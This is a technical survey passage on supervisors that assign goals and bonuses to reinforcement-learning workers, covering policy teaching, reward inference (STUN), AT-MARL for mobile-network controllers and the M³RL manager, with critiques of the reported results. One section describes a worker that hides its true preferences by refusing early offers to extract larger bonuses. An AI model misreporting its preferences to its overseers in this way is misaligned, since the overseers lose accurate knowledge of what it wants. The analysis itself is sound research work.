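$$|S|\,\log_b\frac{R_{\max}}{\delta},\qquad b=\frac{1}{1-1/e}\approx 1.58,\qquad \delta=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma}$$

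where |S| is the number of states and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. With 16 states, a maximum reward of 4, a discount factor of 0.7 and a margin of 0.01, the bound is about 263 rounds. Eliminating hypercubes one at a time could take around $10^{52}$. When only one number is unknown, a cut through the centre removes half the range, as in the wood-and-stone example. Zhang and Parkes returned to the problem with a third author in Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, which also gives conditions for logarithmic convergence.

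In practice the method needs far fewer rounds than the bound allows. Zhang and Parkes simulated the child's walk home with up to 16 states, with parents who wanted the best result within their budget rather than a particular route. Using the most effective way of choosing guesses, the method found that result and proved that the budget allowed nothing better in fewer than seven rounds on average. The bottleneck was computation, as a single calculation took about 20 seconds for 16 states and four to seven minutes for 20 on a desktop computer of the time. The version with a fixed target is easier to compute, and Zhang and Parkes report that it took around ten rounds in a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states.

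Each of those rounds gives the supervisor far more information than a worker's yes or no. The method assumes that the supervisor sees the worker's whole policy, including what it would do in states it rarely visits, and that the worker plans perfectly. It also assumes that the worker's transition probabilities are known, which here means that the supervisor already knows the worker's skills and is uncertain only about its preferences.

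A supervisor without a budget may be able to experiment in other ways. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies an agent that does not know the reward it shares with its partner. The agent learns about the reward by varying its own policy and watching how the partner responds. The paper shows that it can learn efficiently when its policies have a large effect on what happens next. A supervisor could thus learn about a worker's preferences by opening or blocking a route, without offering any payment.

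### Comparing a worker with agents whose rewards are known

Making offers takes time, so a supervisor may have to infer a worker's preferences from its ordinary behaviour. *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, presents STUN, whose agents try to work out from behaviour what unfamiliar teammates are pursuing and then help with it, rather than assigning them goals.

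STUN does not consider every possible reward function. Its designers choose a few components, such as the health of surviving friendly units and the damage to enemy units in the combat game StarCraft. The system then estimates how much weight a teammate gives to each. Before deployment, the designers train surrogate teammates with many different weightings and store examples of what they do. STUN judges a candidate reward R by checking whether surrogates with similar rewards behaved like the unknown teammate:

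$$\hat{p}(o,a\mid R)\propto\sum_{j=1}^{m}K\big((o,a),(o_j,a_j)\big)\,\frac{K_R(R,R_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{m}K_R(R,R_l)}$$

Here (o, a) is what the teammate observed and did, and each of the m stored examples has an observation, action and reward. The functions K and $K_R$ measure similarity and fall towards zero as two items become less alike. Multiplying together the results for all observations and the prior (the probability of R before any observation) gives the posterior (its probability afterwards). Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) developed this estimator in *KD-BIRL* for cases with little data on the agent of interest. It compares observations with stored examples instead of working out optimal behaviour for each candidate reward, as the original Bayesian method did.

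In a simplified example, surrogates at a fork between wood and stone turn towards stone 10 per cent of the time if they have a weak preference for it, and 70 per cent of the time if they have a strong one. If both preferences are equally likely initially, seeing the unknown worker turn towards stone once raises the probability that it has a strong preference to 87.5 per cent. If it turns towards stone three times out of four, the probability exceeds 99 per cent.

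STUN includes a proof that agents learning from the inferred reward will converge on the best policy, as they would if they knew the true reward. The proof requires the estimate to be right on average, so that its errors cancel over many updates. Using the single most probable reward would not meet this requirement. If a weight is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, the most probable value is 0 but the average is 0.4, and a learner that always used 0 would never correct its error.

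STUN's estimate probably does not meet this requirement. Zhang and colleagues base it on a lemma about what happens as the number of stored examples and observations grows without limit, which does not guarantee that an estimate from a short encounter is right on average. Mandyam and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that their estimator narrows down to the set of rewards equivalent to the true one, a set that can have many members.

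The experiments are more encouraging. On one StarCraft map, STUN played alongside 11 kinds of unfamiliar teammate, five of them trained with standard multi-agent algorithms. It averaged a reward of 2.31, against 2.07 for the best of eight alternatives, and came first with nine of the 11. Its advantage was greatest with teams that mixed playing styles. When half the teammates were conservative and half balanced, it scored 1.98, while the next-best method scored 1.21. In a predator-and-prey game where the teammates' rewards changed every 20 epochs, STUN took 5 to 10 epochs to adapt, or a quarter to half of each period.

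Success still depends on having suitable surrogates. If a worker values something outside the chosen components, no weighting can represent its reward. Its training may also make it behave unlike any surrogate with the same aims. Similarly, Wu and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, start from a set of baseline reward profiles and found the choice of profiles "paramount" to recovering the true rewards. STUN's agents also adopt their teammates' reward, so the tests don't cover the partly conflicting goals that Taylor-Davies and colleagues study.

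### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Some uncertainty remains however long a supervisor watches, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities for any policy, since every policy then earns the same reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The strength of a worker's preference matters more to a supervisor that pays bonuses than to a system such as STUN. Suppose one worker values wood at 1 and another values it at 4, and both value stone at 0. If they are equally skilled, both will collect wood every time, and a helper could treat them alike. But the first will switch to stone for a bonus just above 1, while the second needs more than 4. Zhang and Parkes make the same point with a car buyer who will not be swayed by a five-dollar discount.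 Watching the workers collect more wood would not reveal the difference, but offering them 2 for stone would, because the supervisor knows the size of the bonus and can measure their preferences against it.

Even a series of offers can't always show whether a worker dislikes a goal or is bad at it. Take two workers that follow the expected-return rule, so they allow for their own chances of success. Worker A values wood at 3 and stone at 0, and succeeds at either 90 per cent of the time. Worker B values wood at 1 and stone at 0, and succeeds 90 per cent of the time with wood but only 30 per cent with stone. Both need a bonus above 3 to choose stone, Worker A because it likes wood so much, and Worker B because it expects to collect the bonus only a third as often as it would collect wood.

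The two workers will accept and refuse the same offers for stone, so to tell them apart the supervisor has to pay enough for both to accept and then count how often each succeeds. If it values stone at 5 and pays 3.5, it gains 1.35 per attempt from worker A and 0.45 from worker B. Offers are therefore best combined with a record of success such as Shu and Tian's. If the supervisor cannot afford an offer that the worker will accept, it sees only refusals and cannot tell which of the two workers it has.

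### Workers that misreport through their actions

All these methods assume that a worker's behaviour reflects what it wants now. A worker that expects its behaviour to affect later offers may have reason to act differently. In the earlier example, the worker needed 3.3 to switch from wood to stone. If it is certain to succeed and responds honestly, it earns 0.7 more than it required from the offer of 4 and 0.2 more from the offer of 3.5, a total of 0.9 over four rounds. Suppose instead that it refuses 4, then 6, then 7, as the supervisor raises the offer, and accepts 7.5. It then earns 4.2 more than it required in the same number of rounds. The supervisor concludes that the worker needs between 7 and 7.5 to switch and, if stone is worth that much, keeps offering 7.5.

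The supervisor could not detect this from the responses alone, because a worker with a true gap of 7.2 would have given the same ones. Zhang and Parkes rule out the problem by assuming that the worker responds to each set of payments without thinking about later ones, and leave strategic workers to future research. In a footnote to the companion paper, they say that a forward-looking worker may misrepresent its preferences, but that a simple rule can still teach it the desired policy if the worker is patient enough and the budget allows. They do not give the rule or a proof there.

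Shu and Tian's hand-written workers never hold out for a better offer, because they consider only the current contract. A worker trained on isolated contracts could not have learned to do so either. One trained on long series of contracts might have learned that refusing early offers brings better ones, and it would keep refusing them after its developers froze its policy.

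## Assigning goals without payment: a supervisor for mobile-network controllers

In the mobile network that Dey and colleagues study, the supervisor pays nothing and the controllers pursue whatever targets they receive. The supervisor therefore doesn't need to estimate their preferences or make them offers, and no controller can hold out for a bigger bonus. The difficulty is that controllers can interfere with each other, so two that each follow instructions can still produce a bad result together.

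### Six workers under a simple rule

Each controller is a group of three workers, one each for video calls, the low-latency service and the traffic from small devices. Every service therefore has two workers, one from the priority controller and one from the bit-rate controller, which caps the speed of each user's connection. For video calls, both workers monitor the quality that users experience, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the other two services, they monitor packet loss.

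Perepu and colleagues designed these workers for an earlier system. Each worker sees the current reading for its service, the target, the number of users and a combined score for all three services. At every step it moves its setting one notch up or down, with no option to leave the setting alone. A service with reading $o_j$ and target $g_j$ scores

$$r_j=1-\frac{|o_j-g_j|}{\Delta_j}$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the largest possible gap. The score falls on both sides of the target, so a service loses points even for doing better than required. The combined score is a weighted sum, $G=\sum_j\rho_j r_j$, in which a higher weight $\rho_j$ favours a service when capacity runs short. Perepu and colleagues trained the three workers in each group together to raise G. They drew new random targets for every episode so that the workers would learn to follow any target.

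They trained the two groups separately to save computation, and never let both act at once. A hand-written supervisor chose a group every five steps. If every user's connection was running at its maximum bit rate, the cap was limiting their speeds, so the supervisor activated the bit-rate group. Otherwise it activated the priority group.

Even this crude supervision helped. On an emulated network with 20 Mbps of radio capacity, the average distance from the video target was 1.49 with the priority group alone, 0.97 with the bit-rate group alone and 0.25 when the supervisor alternated between them. With only 4 Mbps, alternating was still best for video and the low-latency service. It was slightly worse than the priority group alone for the small devices (1.94 against 1.84), which need so little bandwidth that a higher cap hardly helps.

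Dey and colleagues object to the rule because an expert has to extend it for every new service or setting. They also object that it gives each group five steps whether or not the group needs them, and that one group is always idle while the other works.

### Two workers on one target

Letting both groups work at once should save time, but the supervisor must then choose targets for two workers that monitor the same measure. The network did not settle when both groups received its final targets, so Dey and colleagues trained a supervisor to set intermediate ones. This supervisor still sent the same target to both workers on a service, and the readings swung around their targets without converging.

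Suppose video quality is 2, the target is 3, and either worker could close the gap alone. Both raise their settings, and the quality overshoots. Both then lower their settings. Neither allows for the other's contribution, because the other group was never active while it was learning. Delays probably make matters worse. Perepu and colleagues waited 40 seconds to observe the effect of a priority change and 10 seconds for a bit-rate change. A worker that acts before the other's last change has taken effect will correct an error that is already shrinking.

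Dey and colleagues next cut each intermediate target in half and sent one half to each worker, so that a quality target of 3 became 1.5 for both. They describe this as an intuitive way to share a job between two cooperative systems, but only a starting point. It worked better, although it is hard to say why. Halving suits a job in which each worker supplies part of a total, such as moving a pile of bricks. Here both workers measure the quality of the whole service, so a worker with a target of 1.5 has reason to make the video worse when the quality is 2. Halving has the opposite effect on packet loss, where lower is better, because it tightens a limit of 2 per cent to 1 per cent for both workers.

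One possible explanation is that the supervisor trained with the halving in place and learned to propose twice the intended target, at least where the doubled number stayed within range. Dey and colleagues do not list the targets it proposed, so this is a guess.

### How AT-MARL sets a target for each worker

AT-MARL, the method Dey and colleagues settled on, gives every worker its own target. With three services and two groups, there are six targets, and the supervisor can revise them as the network changes. It can assign a large change to one worker on a service and a small change to the other, or keep a worker roughly where it is by setting its target close to the current reading. AT-MARL takes its architecture from Shu and Tian's manager but leaves out the bonuses.

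The supervisor works in a loop:

1. For each worker i it holds a capability vector, the counterpart of Shu and Tian's performance history. The vector has one entry for each goal p on a list, and the entry $\rho_{t,p}^i$ is the probability that the worker reaches that goal within time t. A small neural network, the encoder, compresses this vector.
2. A further layer merges the result with what the worker is doing now: its state $s_t^i$, its action $a_t^i$ and its current goal $g_t^i$. The output is an embedding $m_t^i$, a short list of numbers that summarises the worker.
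3. A fusion network combines the embeddings of all the workers with the global goals, which are the targets that customers have set for the network. This produces a context $c_{t+1}$.
4. The goal policy $\pi_g$ turns the context into a new sub-goal for each worker.
5. The workers act on their sub-goals, and the supervisor observes the results and starts again.

Only the supervisor learns. It uses an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) proposes sub-goals and another (the critic) estimates how well things will go from a given situation. Dey, Perepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adaptive IMFs*, a follow-up, write out the signal that trains the actor:

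$$\hat A(\mathbf{u}\mid S_G)=r(S_G,\mathbf{u})+\gamma\hat V(S_G')-\hat V(S_G)$$

Here $S_G$ is the situation including the global goals, $\mathbf{u}$ is the set of sub-goals, $r$ is the reward for the whole network, and $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate before and after the step. If the network does better than the critic's estimate, the result is positive and training makes the actor more likely to choose those sub-goals in similar situations.

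The capability vector is the least convincing part of the design. It assumes that a worker's chance of reaching a goal depends only on that worker, but whether a priority worker can bring video quality to 3 also depends on what the bit-rate worker is doing at the time. Dey and colleagues cite Shu and Tian for the vector but do not say how they estimated the probabilities or how many goals it lists, even though the targets lie on a continuous scale. They also did not run AT-MARL without the vector, so their results do not show whether it helps.

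Adding a worker also takes more effort than the term "ad hoc" suggests. Each worker has its own encoder and merging layer, so the supervisor needs new components and further training for each addition, even if the existing workers stay the same.

### Results on the emulated network

Dey and colleagues tested the methods on the same emulator, with 10 Mbps of radio capacity and users spread evenly over four base stations. Their error measure averages the distance from the target T as a fraction of T:

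$$\text{IAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{|\text{KPI}[k]-T|}{T}$$

KPI[k] is the reading at step k, and counting starts when the reading first comes within 10 per cent of its target. The researchers then rearranged the users across the base stations in a bell-shaped distribution that was absent from the supervisor's training.

| Users | Supervisor | Error, video quality | Error, low-latency packet loss | Error, small-device packet loss |
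|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Rule-based | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.87 |
| Spread evenly | Halved targets | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Spread evenly | AT-MARL | 0.364 | 0.417 | 0.575 |
| Bell-shaped | Rule-based | 0.64 | 2.31 | 4.74 |
| Bell-shaped | Halved targets | 0.62 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| Bell-shaped | AT-MARL | 0.421 | 0.397 | 0.614 |
| Bell-shaped | AT-MARL, supervisor retrained | 0.341 | 0.287 | 0.511 |

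AT-MARL beat both the rule and the halved targets on every measure. When users were spread evenly, however, halving the targets achieved between 62 and 73 per cent of AT-MARL's improvement over the rule. Most of that improvement therefore came from letting both groups work at once under a learned supervisor, and the rest came from giving each worker separate targets.

When the user distribution changed, the rule-based system's error rose by a quarter for video and to about two and a half times its previous level for packet loss. AT-MARL's error rose by 16 per cent for video and 7 per cent for the small devices, and fell by 5 per cent for the low-latency service. Dey and colleagues also retrained the supervisor on the new distribution, with the workers still frozen, as an upper bound on its performance. The original supervisor's errors were 20 to 38 per cent higher than the retrained supervisor's.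 The retrained supervisor also did better than AT-MARL did with evenly spread users, so the new distribution was unfamiliar but not especially difficult.

In another test the distribution changed at steps 20 and 30 of a run. Performance dipped slightly each time and recovered once the supervisor had issued new sub-goals. Dey and colleagues also ran AT-MARL with five services, which required ten sub-goals, and report that it controlled them accurately. They give a graph for this test but no error figures or comparison with another method.

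The absolute errors are harder to interpret than the ranking. Taken literally, an error of 0.364 means that video quality was on average 36 per cent away from its target after first coming within 10 per cent of it, which fits poorly with the claim that AT-MARL eliminated oscillations in most cases. Some of the error may be harmless, because results that are better than the target also count as errors. For example, a service with no packet loss, against a limit of 2 per cent, has an error of 1. The formula, as printed, also starts counting once a reading is at least 90 per cent of its target. Packet loss that begins above its limit meets that condition immediately, so its error would cover the whole approach to the target, while the error for video would not.

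AT-MARL converged in 14 steps on average, compared with 20 for the rule, which Dey and colleagues present as a time saving of about 30 per cent. They do not say how long a step lasts, however, and AT-MARL could be slower if its steps are longer. With the waiting times in Perepu and colleagues' system, the rule's 20 steps would take 500 seconds if they were divided equally between the groups, with ten lasting 40 seconds and ten lasting 10. AT-MARL's 14 steps would take 560 seconds if both groups acted at every step and had to wait 40 seconds for the slower effect.

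### Checking the claims

Dey and colleagues write of contracts made up of "goals or bonuses", but goals were enough in this experiment because the supposedly self-interested workers had no competing objectives. Each had learned to raise a score that it shared with the rest of its group. The experiment shows that a supervisor can keep obedient workers from interfering with one another, but it did not test workers with conflicting objectives, such as a controller that a vendor had trained to favour the vendor's own service.

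Dey and colleagues also trained both groups of workers themselves, with the same algorithm and on the same emulator. The groups were unfamiliar with each other, which is the minimum the problem requires, but controllers in a real network could differ much more.

The paper reports that AT-MARL outperforms halving by 21 per cent "as seen in IAE values". With users spread evenly, the table gives reductions of 13 per cent for video, 23 per cent for the low-latency service and 41 per cent for the small devices, an average of 26 per cent. With the bell-shaped distribution, the reductions are 32, 40 and 40 per cent. None of these figures matches the reported 21 per cent, which may understate the method's advantage.

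A larger weakness is that Dey and colleagues report neither the spread over repeated runs nor the number of runs used for each result. The differences in packet loss between AT-MARL and the rule are so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. But a different random seed in training might account for the difference between 0.42 and 0.364 for video, or for the small improvement in the low-latency service when the users moved.

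The group also describes the network's capacity inconsistently. In 2023, Dey and colleagues said 10 Mbps was enough to meet every target. In the 2024 follow-up, on the same emulator, they described 10 Mbps as not enough and 20 Mbps as just enough. The number of users may have changed between the papers. If 10 Mbps was also too little in 2023, no supervisor could have reduced every error to zero, and the experiment tested how well each method divided insufficient capacity. The ranking would still stand, because every method had the same capacity.

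Two further comparisons would have been useful. The first is with a system that trains all six workers together, which would show how much performance is lost by keeping them frozen. The second is with a much simpler supervisor that always runs the same three workers. In Perepu and colleagues' test with plenty of capacity, the bit-rate group did better than the priority group for video, and the priority group did better for both kinds of packet loss. The simpler supervisor could therefore run one bit-rate worker for video alongside two priority workers for the other services, and switch off the remaining three. No two active workers would share a measure, although they would still compete for capacity. If this matched AT-MARL, the network would not need a learned supervisor.

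### Changing priorities while the network runs

An operator may want the low-latency service to come first while a factory is running, and streaming to come first during a match. AT-MARL's supervisor learns one fixed set of priorities, so a change means training it again. The 2024 follow-up removes this restriction. It writes the operator's objective as

$$Z=\sum_i P_i\,f_i(T_i-x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the current reading, $T_i$ the target, $P_i$ the priority, and $f_i$ a utility function that determines how much a given gap matters. The options are a linear function of the gap, its logarithm and its square. When a gap shrinks from 7 to 5, the linear form counts an improvement of 2, the logarithmic form about a third and the quadratic form 24.

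Dey and colleagues tell the supervisor about these choices through one additional number for each service:

$$y_i=P_i\,\frac{f(|\text{current reading}-\text{target}|)}{f(\text{range of the measure})}$$

A small neural network processes these numbers and passes the result to the fusion stage. Dey and colleagues trained the supervisor only with linear functions and with every priority set to 1, then changed the functions and priorities without retraining it.

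The formula may explain how a supervisor could respond to priorities that were absent from its training. Suppose video quality is 0.4 below its target on a scale that spans 4 points. With a linear function and a priority of 1, y is 0.1. Raising the priority to 5 makes y 0.5, the same value that a 2-point shortfall would have produced in training. The supervisor can therefore treat an important service like one that is far off target, which it has already learned to handle.

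The same reasoning does not explain the results for quadratic functions. With a quadratic function, the gap of 0.4 gives a y of 0.01, a tenth of the linear value, which should make the service look less urgent, but Dey and colleagues report the reverse. Their example of a gap shrinking from 7 to 5 does not explain this, because no gap on a five-point quality scale is that large and the formula divides the gap by the range. The supervisor also receives the raw readings, and may have learned something from combining them with y that the formula alone does not reveal.

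In the first comparison, with 20 Mbps, Dey and colleagues gave the low-latency service a quadratic function and raised the small devices' priority to 5. The new supervisor met all three targets without retraining, and the 2023 version did much worse. When they trained each version on these settings from the start, both performed well.

They then cut the capacity to 10 Mbps, so that the supervisor had to choose between services, and raised one service's priority in stages from 1 to 10. With logarithmic functions for all three services, the favoured service's error fell steadily and the others' errors rose, as an operator would want. Quadratic functions had a stronger effect. Dey and colleagues say that, at a priority of 8, the video error improved by "more than 100%" over the logarithmic case. An error cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so they presumably mean that it more than halved.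 The supervisor also followed the priorities when each service had a different function and when all the functions were linear.

The comparison with the 2023 version is lopsided, because that supervisor has no input for priorities or utility functions and so could not respond when the operator's wishes changed. Dey and colleagues report that its error kept oscillating as they raised the priority. Some of this may come from the workers, which receive a combined score that could depend on the priorities. The rest may be variation between runs, which neither paper measures. Each point on the follow-up's graphs comes from a single run. The follow-up's errors also cover all 20 steps of a run, so they are not comparable with those from 2023.

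The last and largest of the group's experiments adds workers that move users' sessions between central and edge sites, and one that limits how much computing capacity a service may use. The supervisor now directs four systems towards six targets, including response times for two services and power consumption for the small devices. Some targets conflict, since serving a user from an edge site shortens the response time but uses 60 or 70 units of power instead of 50. Dey and colleagues trained the supervisor with equal priorities and linear functions, then changed several of each at once. It again outperformed the 2023 version, and power consumption improved by about 20 per cent. The low-latency service's response time, with a quadratic function and a priority of 1, reached its target before the small devices' packet loss, which had a linear function and a priority of 5. The choice of function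 can therefore outweigh the priorities an operator sets.

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments, and the original team has published little since. rankdblp's *Kaushik Dey*, a list of the lead researcher's papers, has one entry after 2024. The nearest later comparison, in *Harnessing the Power of LLMs, Informers and Decision Transformers for Intent-driven RAN* (2025), is between a different method and a manager that turns requests such as "Increase throughput by 10%" into goals for a worker. That manager and its worker learn together, so the comparison does not test whether a manager can direct frozen workers. *Inter-Agent Conflict and Resolution* (2026), a draft on automated network management, still describes how such agents coexist as "comparatively neglected".

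## Assigning goals and bonuses together: the M³RL manager

AT-MARL borrowed its design from M³RL (Mind-aware Multi-agent Management Reinforcement Learning) but left out the bonuses because its controllers pursue any target they receive. M³RL is for self-interested workers, which need a reason to cooperate. Shu and Tian presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019, and it is still the main learned method for directing such workers. Its supervisor, called the manager, chooses a goal and a bonus for each worker and revises both while the team works.

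As in the formal statement of the problem, the supervisor maximizes the value of the goals that workers reach under contract minus the bonuses it pays, with later amounts discounted. The workers' own rewards do not count. In the basic experiment, every resource is worth 3 and the bonuses are 1 and 2. A supervisor that always paid 2 would earn 1 per resource, while one that knew when 1 was enough would sometimes earn 2. Knowing a worker's preferences can therefore double the profit on a resource, but the supervisor earns nothing if the worker lacks the skill to collect it.

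### How the supervisor chooses a contract

For each worker i, the supervisor combines three things: the worker's current state $s_i$, the mind tracker's summary $m_i$ of its recent behaviour, and the encoded record $h_i$ of its past contracts. It merges them into one vector per worker, then averages the vectors across the team to produce a context, c. Two output layers turn this information into probabilities, one over goals and one over bonuses:

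$$\pi^g(g\mid s_i,m_i,h_i,c)\qquad\qquad \pi^b(b\mid s_i,m_i,h_i,c)$$

The manager draws each worker's goal from $\pi^g$ and its bonus from $\pi^b$. Because the context includes information about the rest of the team, the manager can send a mediocre stone digger to collect stone when no better one is present.

Drawing each contract separately means the supervisor doesn't have to choose among every possible combination of contracts. There are 4,096 combinations with four workers, four goals and two bonuses, and about 110 billion with the eight workers, eight goals and three bonuses of the harder experiment. But the supervisor may send two similar workers after the last piece of stone, because neither draw depends on the other.

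The supervisor also draws a worker's goal and bonus separately. Suppose a worker needs a bonus of 1 to collect wood and 2 to collect stone, and the supervisor gives the two goals equal probability and does the same for the two bonuses. Half of its contracts will then have the wrong bonus, either too much for wood or too little for stone. This matters less when the worker keeps its goal for several steps, because the mind tracker's summary includes the previous contract and the bonus policy can adjust to it.

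Averaging lets the same networks handle a team of any size, but it loses the number of agents, so duplicating every agent in a team leaves the average unchanged. This could make the supervisor's estimate of future reward inaccurate for a larger team, although the supervisor needs that estimate only during training.

### Predicting achievements and payments separately

M³RL, like AT-MARL, uses actor-critic training, which requires an estimate of how much reward will follow from the current situation. A standard critic gives this estimate as a single number. Shu and Tian instead use a form of successor representation, a technique that normally predicts how often an agent will visit each state. Their version predicts how often workers will reach each goal under contract and how often the supervisor will pay each bonus.

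Let $\phi^g_t$ be a list of how many workers reach each assigned goal at step t, and $\phi^b_t$ a list of how many receive each bonus. The two predictions are

$$\Phi^g(c^t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi^g_t+\gamma\,\phi^g_{t+1}+\gamma^2\phi^g_{t+2}+\cdots\right],\qquad \Phi^b(c^t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi^b_t+\gamma\,\phi^b_{t+1}+\gamma^2\phi^b_{t+2}+\cdots\right]$$

and the value function combines them:

$$V(c^t)=\mathbf{v}^\top\Phi^g(c^t)-\mathbf{w}^\top\Phi^b(c^t)$$

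Here **v** lists the value of each goal to the supervisor and **w** the bonus amounts. Ignoring discounting, suppose the supervisor expects one team to collect six resources worth 3 each, paying a bonus of 1 for each of four resources and 2 for each of the other two. That team's value is 18 − 8 = 10. A team expected to collect five resources for a bonus of 1 each also has a value of 15 − 5 = 10. A standard critic would learn the same value for both teams, but the successor representation distinguishes the team that collects more from the one that receives less in bonuses.

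The separate predictions help most when many goals have no value of their own. If a worker collects raw material worth nothing to the supervisor, the count of goals reached changes even though the value function does not change directly. The network can therefore learn long before the team produces anything valuable, and the policies can use what it learns because they share its earlier layers.

As in AT-MARL, training favours choices that turn out better than the critic predicted. M³RL compares the prediction with the whole discounted return that followed:

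$$A(c^t)=\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^\tau r^{t+\tau}-V(c^t)$$

Every worker's contract gets the same A, so a bad contract gets some of the credit when the rest of the team does well. The supervisor therefore needs many episodes with different teams to tell which contracts helped.

### One training episode

Shu and Tian keep a population of 40 workers and draw a new team from it for each episode. An episode runs as follows:

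1. The supervisor retrieves each team member's record and offers everyone a random goal with the lowest bonus. A few workers, chosen at random, will keep that goal for the whole episode as an experiment.
2. Each worker signs or refuses. The signature affects only how the supervisor updates the worker's record, since the policies do not receive it as an input.
3. The workers act. The supervisor collects the value of any goals reached under contract, pays the bonuses, and updates its summary of each worker and the team average.
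4. If the minimum contract length has passed, the supervisor draws new goals for all workers except those keeping an experimental goal. It also draws bonuses.
5. When a signed contract ends, the supervisor records whether the worker succeeded.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the team finishes or runs out of time. Training then updates the goal and bonus policies, the successor representation and the action predictions together.

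The minimum contract length prevents the supervisor from changing a worker's goal before the worker has had time to achieve anything. Shu and Tian tried several lengths and found that short contracts worked better when workers only had to collect resources, because the supervisor could redirect a worker as soon as it finished or turned out to be unsuitable. Longer contracts worked better when a worker had to wait for others to produce what it needed. For their main experiments, they set the minimum to one step for collecting and ten for crafting. With the ten-step minimum, the supervisor revises all goals together every ten steps, so a worker that finishes after three steps keeps its old goal for another seven.

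The text describes the minimum as limiting changes to both goals and bonuses, but the pseudocode fixes only the goal and draws a new bonus at every step. Under the pseudocode, the worker receives whatever bonus was on offer just before it arrived, so a supervisor could in principle attract a worker with a bonus of 2 and cut it to 1 at the last moment. A worker that relied on the original offer would lose out, but the scripted workers in these experiments have some protection because they compare their options again at every step and can turn away.

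Crafting needs an extra phase at the start of training. An untrained supervisor pays workers for materials that nobody turns into a finished product, so almost every payment looks like a loss. It could learn to stop hiring before it had ever profited from hiring. To prevent this, for a fixed number of episodes, Shu and Tian set the payments to zero when updating the networks. They call this a loan, because they still subtract every payment from the rewards they report.

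### Resource Collection and Crafting

Both experiments take place in a simple grid world based on the game Minecraft.

| | Resource Collection | Crafting |
|---|---|---|
| Workers present | 4 | 8 |
| Goals | 4 | 8 |
| Value to the supervisor | 3 per resource | 10 per top-level item, 0 for everything else |
| Bonuses | 1 or 2 | 0 (no employment), 1 or 2 |
| Minimum contract length | 1 step | 10 steps |

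In Resource Collection, the map contains ten resources of four types. Each worker values its favourite type at 1 and the others at 0. There are three settings:

- *S1:* Each worker can dig up to three types, including its favourite.
- *S2:* Each worker can dig only one type, which may not be its favourite.
- *S3:* Each worker can dig only one type, and its favourite changes at random every episode.

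In S1, a worker can always be useful while doing what it likes, so the supervisor mainly has to avoid overpaying and cover all four resource types. In S2 and S3, even a perfect supervisor will often leave resources in the ground, because a random team of four can dig on average only 68 per cent of the types if all four skills are equally common.

In Crafting, workers put raw materials and crafted items into a shared inventory. A top-level item requires an intermediate item, which a worker must first make at the correct workstation. There are enough materials for one or two top-level items, and the two kinds need some of the same materials, so the supervisor has to choose which to make. Each worker can craft only one kind of item and would rather collect a particular raw material, so a crafting contract needs a bonus of 2 to outweigh that preference. Every top-level item involves at least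 two such contracts, which leaves at most 6 of the 10 to cover materials and profit.

### What each part contributes

Shu and Tian compared the full method with versions that each lacked one part, and ran each experiment five times. The full method learned best in every setting, and the differences were larger in S3 and Crafting. In Crafting, the successor representation and the action predictions mattered most, because without them the network had almost nothing to learn from. Identifying workers by their recent movements was slow in Resource Collection and did not work at all in Crafting.

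They also tested a much simpler supervisor that treats each worker as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Each combination of goal and bonus is one option, which gives 8 per worker in Resource Collection and 24 in Crafting. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) takes each option's average payoff so far, adds extra credit if the option has rarely been tried, and picks the option with the highest total.

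M³RL did better than the bandits in every setting. This is unsurprising because a bandit ignores the current state of the map. It may keep offering a contract for stone after the stone has run out, because that contract's average return is still good. Crafting poses a further problem if each bandit counts only the profit from its own worker's contracts. Collecting materials then counts only as a cost, so the bandits have no incentive to pay for the materials the team needs.

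The known-types version receives each worker's true skills and preferences instead of the worker's record. M³RL reached a similar reward by the end of training, so in these environments the supervisor lost little by having to learn about its workers. But the known-types version still has to learn how to use the information, and Shu and Tian do not calculate the best possible set of contracts, so their results don't show how far either supervisor was from the optimum.

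M³RL's advantage grew when preferences ranged from 0 to 3, resources were worth 5 and bonuses could be as high as 4. Paying the highest bonus would leave a profit of 1 per resource, while paying the lowest would leave 4, so choosing the right bonus mattered more than before. The action predictions were especially helpful in this test and in S3.

### New teams, new maps and unreliable workers

In Shu and Tian's adaptation tests, exploring worker by worker helped the supervisor adapt when workers' skills changed and when 75 per cent of the team was replaced every 2,000 episodes. Skills first changed after 100,000 episodes of training. This exploration helped most when a change made new types of resource collectable or forced the Crafting team to switch to a different top-level item. After milder changes, the existing policy remained fairly stable.

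The supervisor also coped with teams of different sizes. Its reward rose with the number of workers and then levelled off, as expected with a fixed number of resources. With small teams it beat the known-types version. Extra information should not be a disadvantage, so that version may have become too dependent on the team size it saw in training. In another test, a few additional walls made routes longer and workers' intentions harder to read. Performance fell most in S3, where the supervisor depends most on reading those intentions.

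Shu and Tian made the workers less reliable by replacing a share of their actions with random ones, and trained supervisors to manage them. With up to 20 per cent random actions, the results were close to those with fully reliable workers. If each random action is equally likely to be any of the five available, it matches the planned one a fifth of the time, so 20 per cent randomness changes only about 16 per cent of actions. With more randomness, the reward fell further, and Crafting teams could run out of time before making any top-level items. The supervisors trained with erratic workers from the start, so the test does not show what would happen if reliable workers became erratic after training.

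### Workers trained by reinforcement learning

Only one experiment uses workers that learned their behaviour. For Resource Collection, Shu and Tian trained ten workers on each of the four goals, each with a different random seed. The supervisor learned more slowly with these workers because their behaviour was less predictable and less rational, but it eventually did about as well as with scripted ones.

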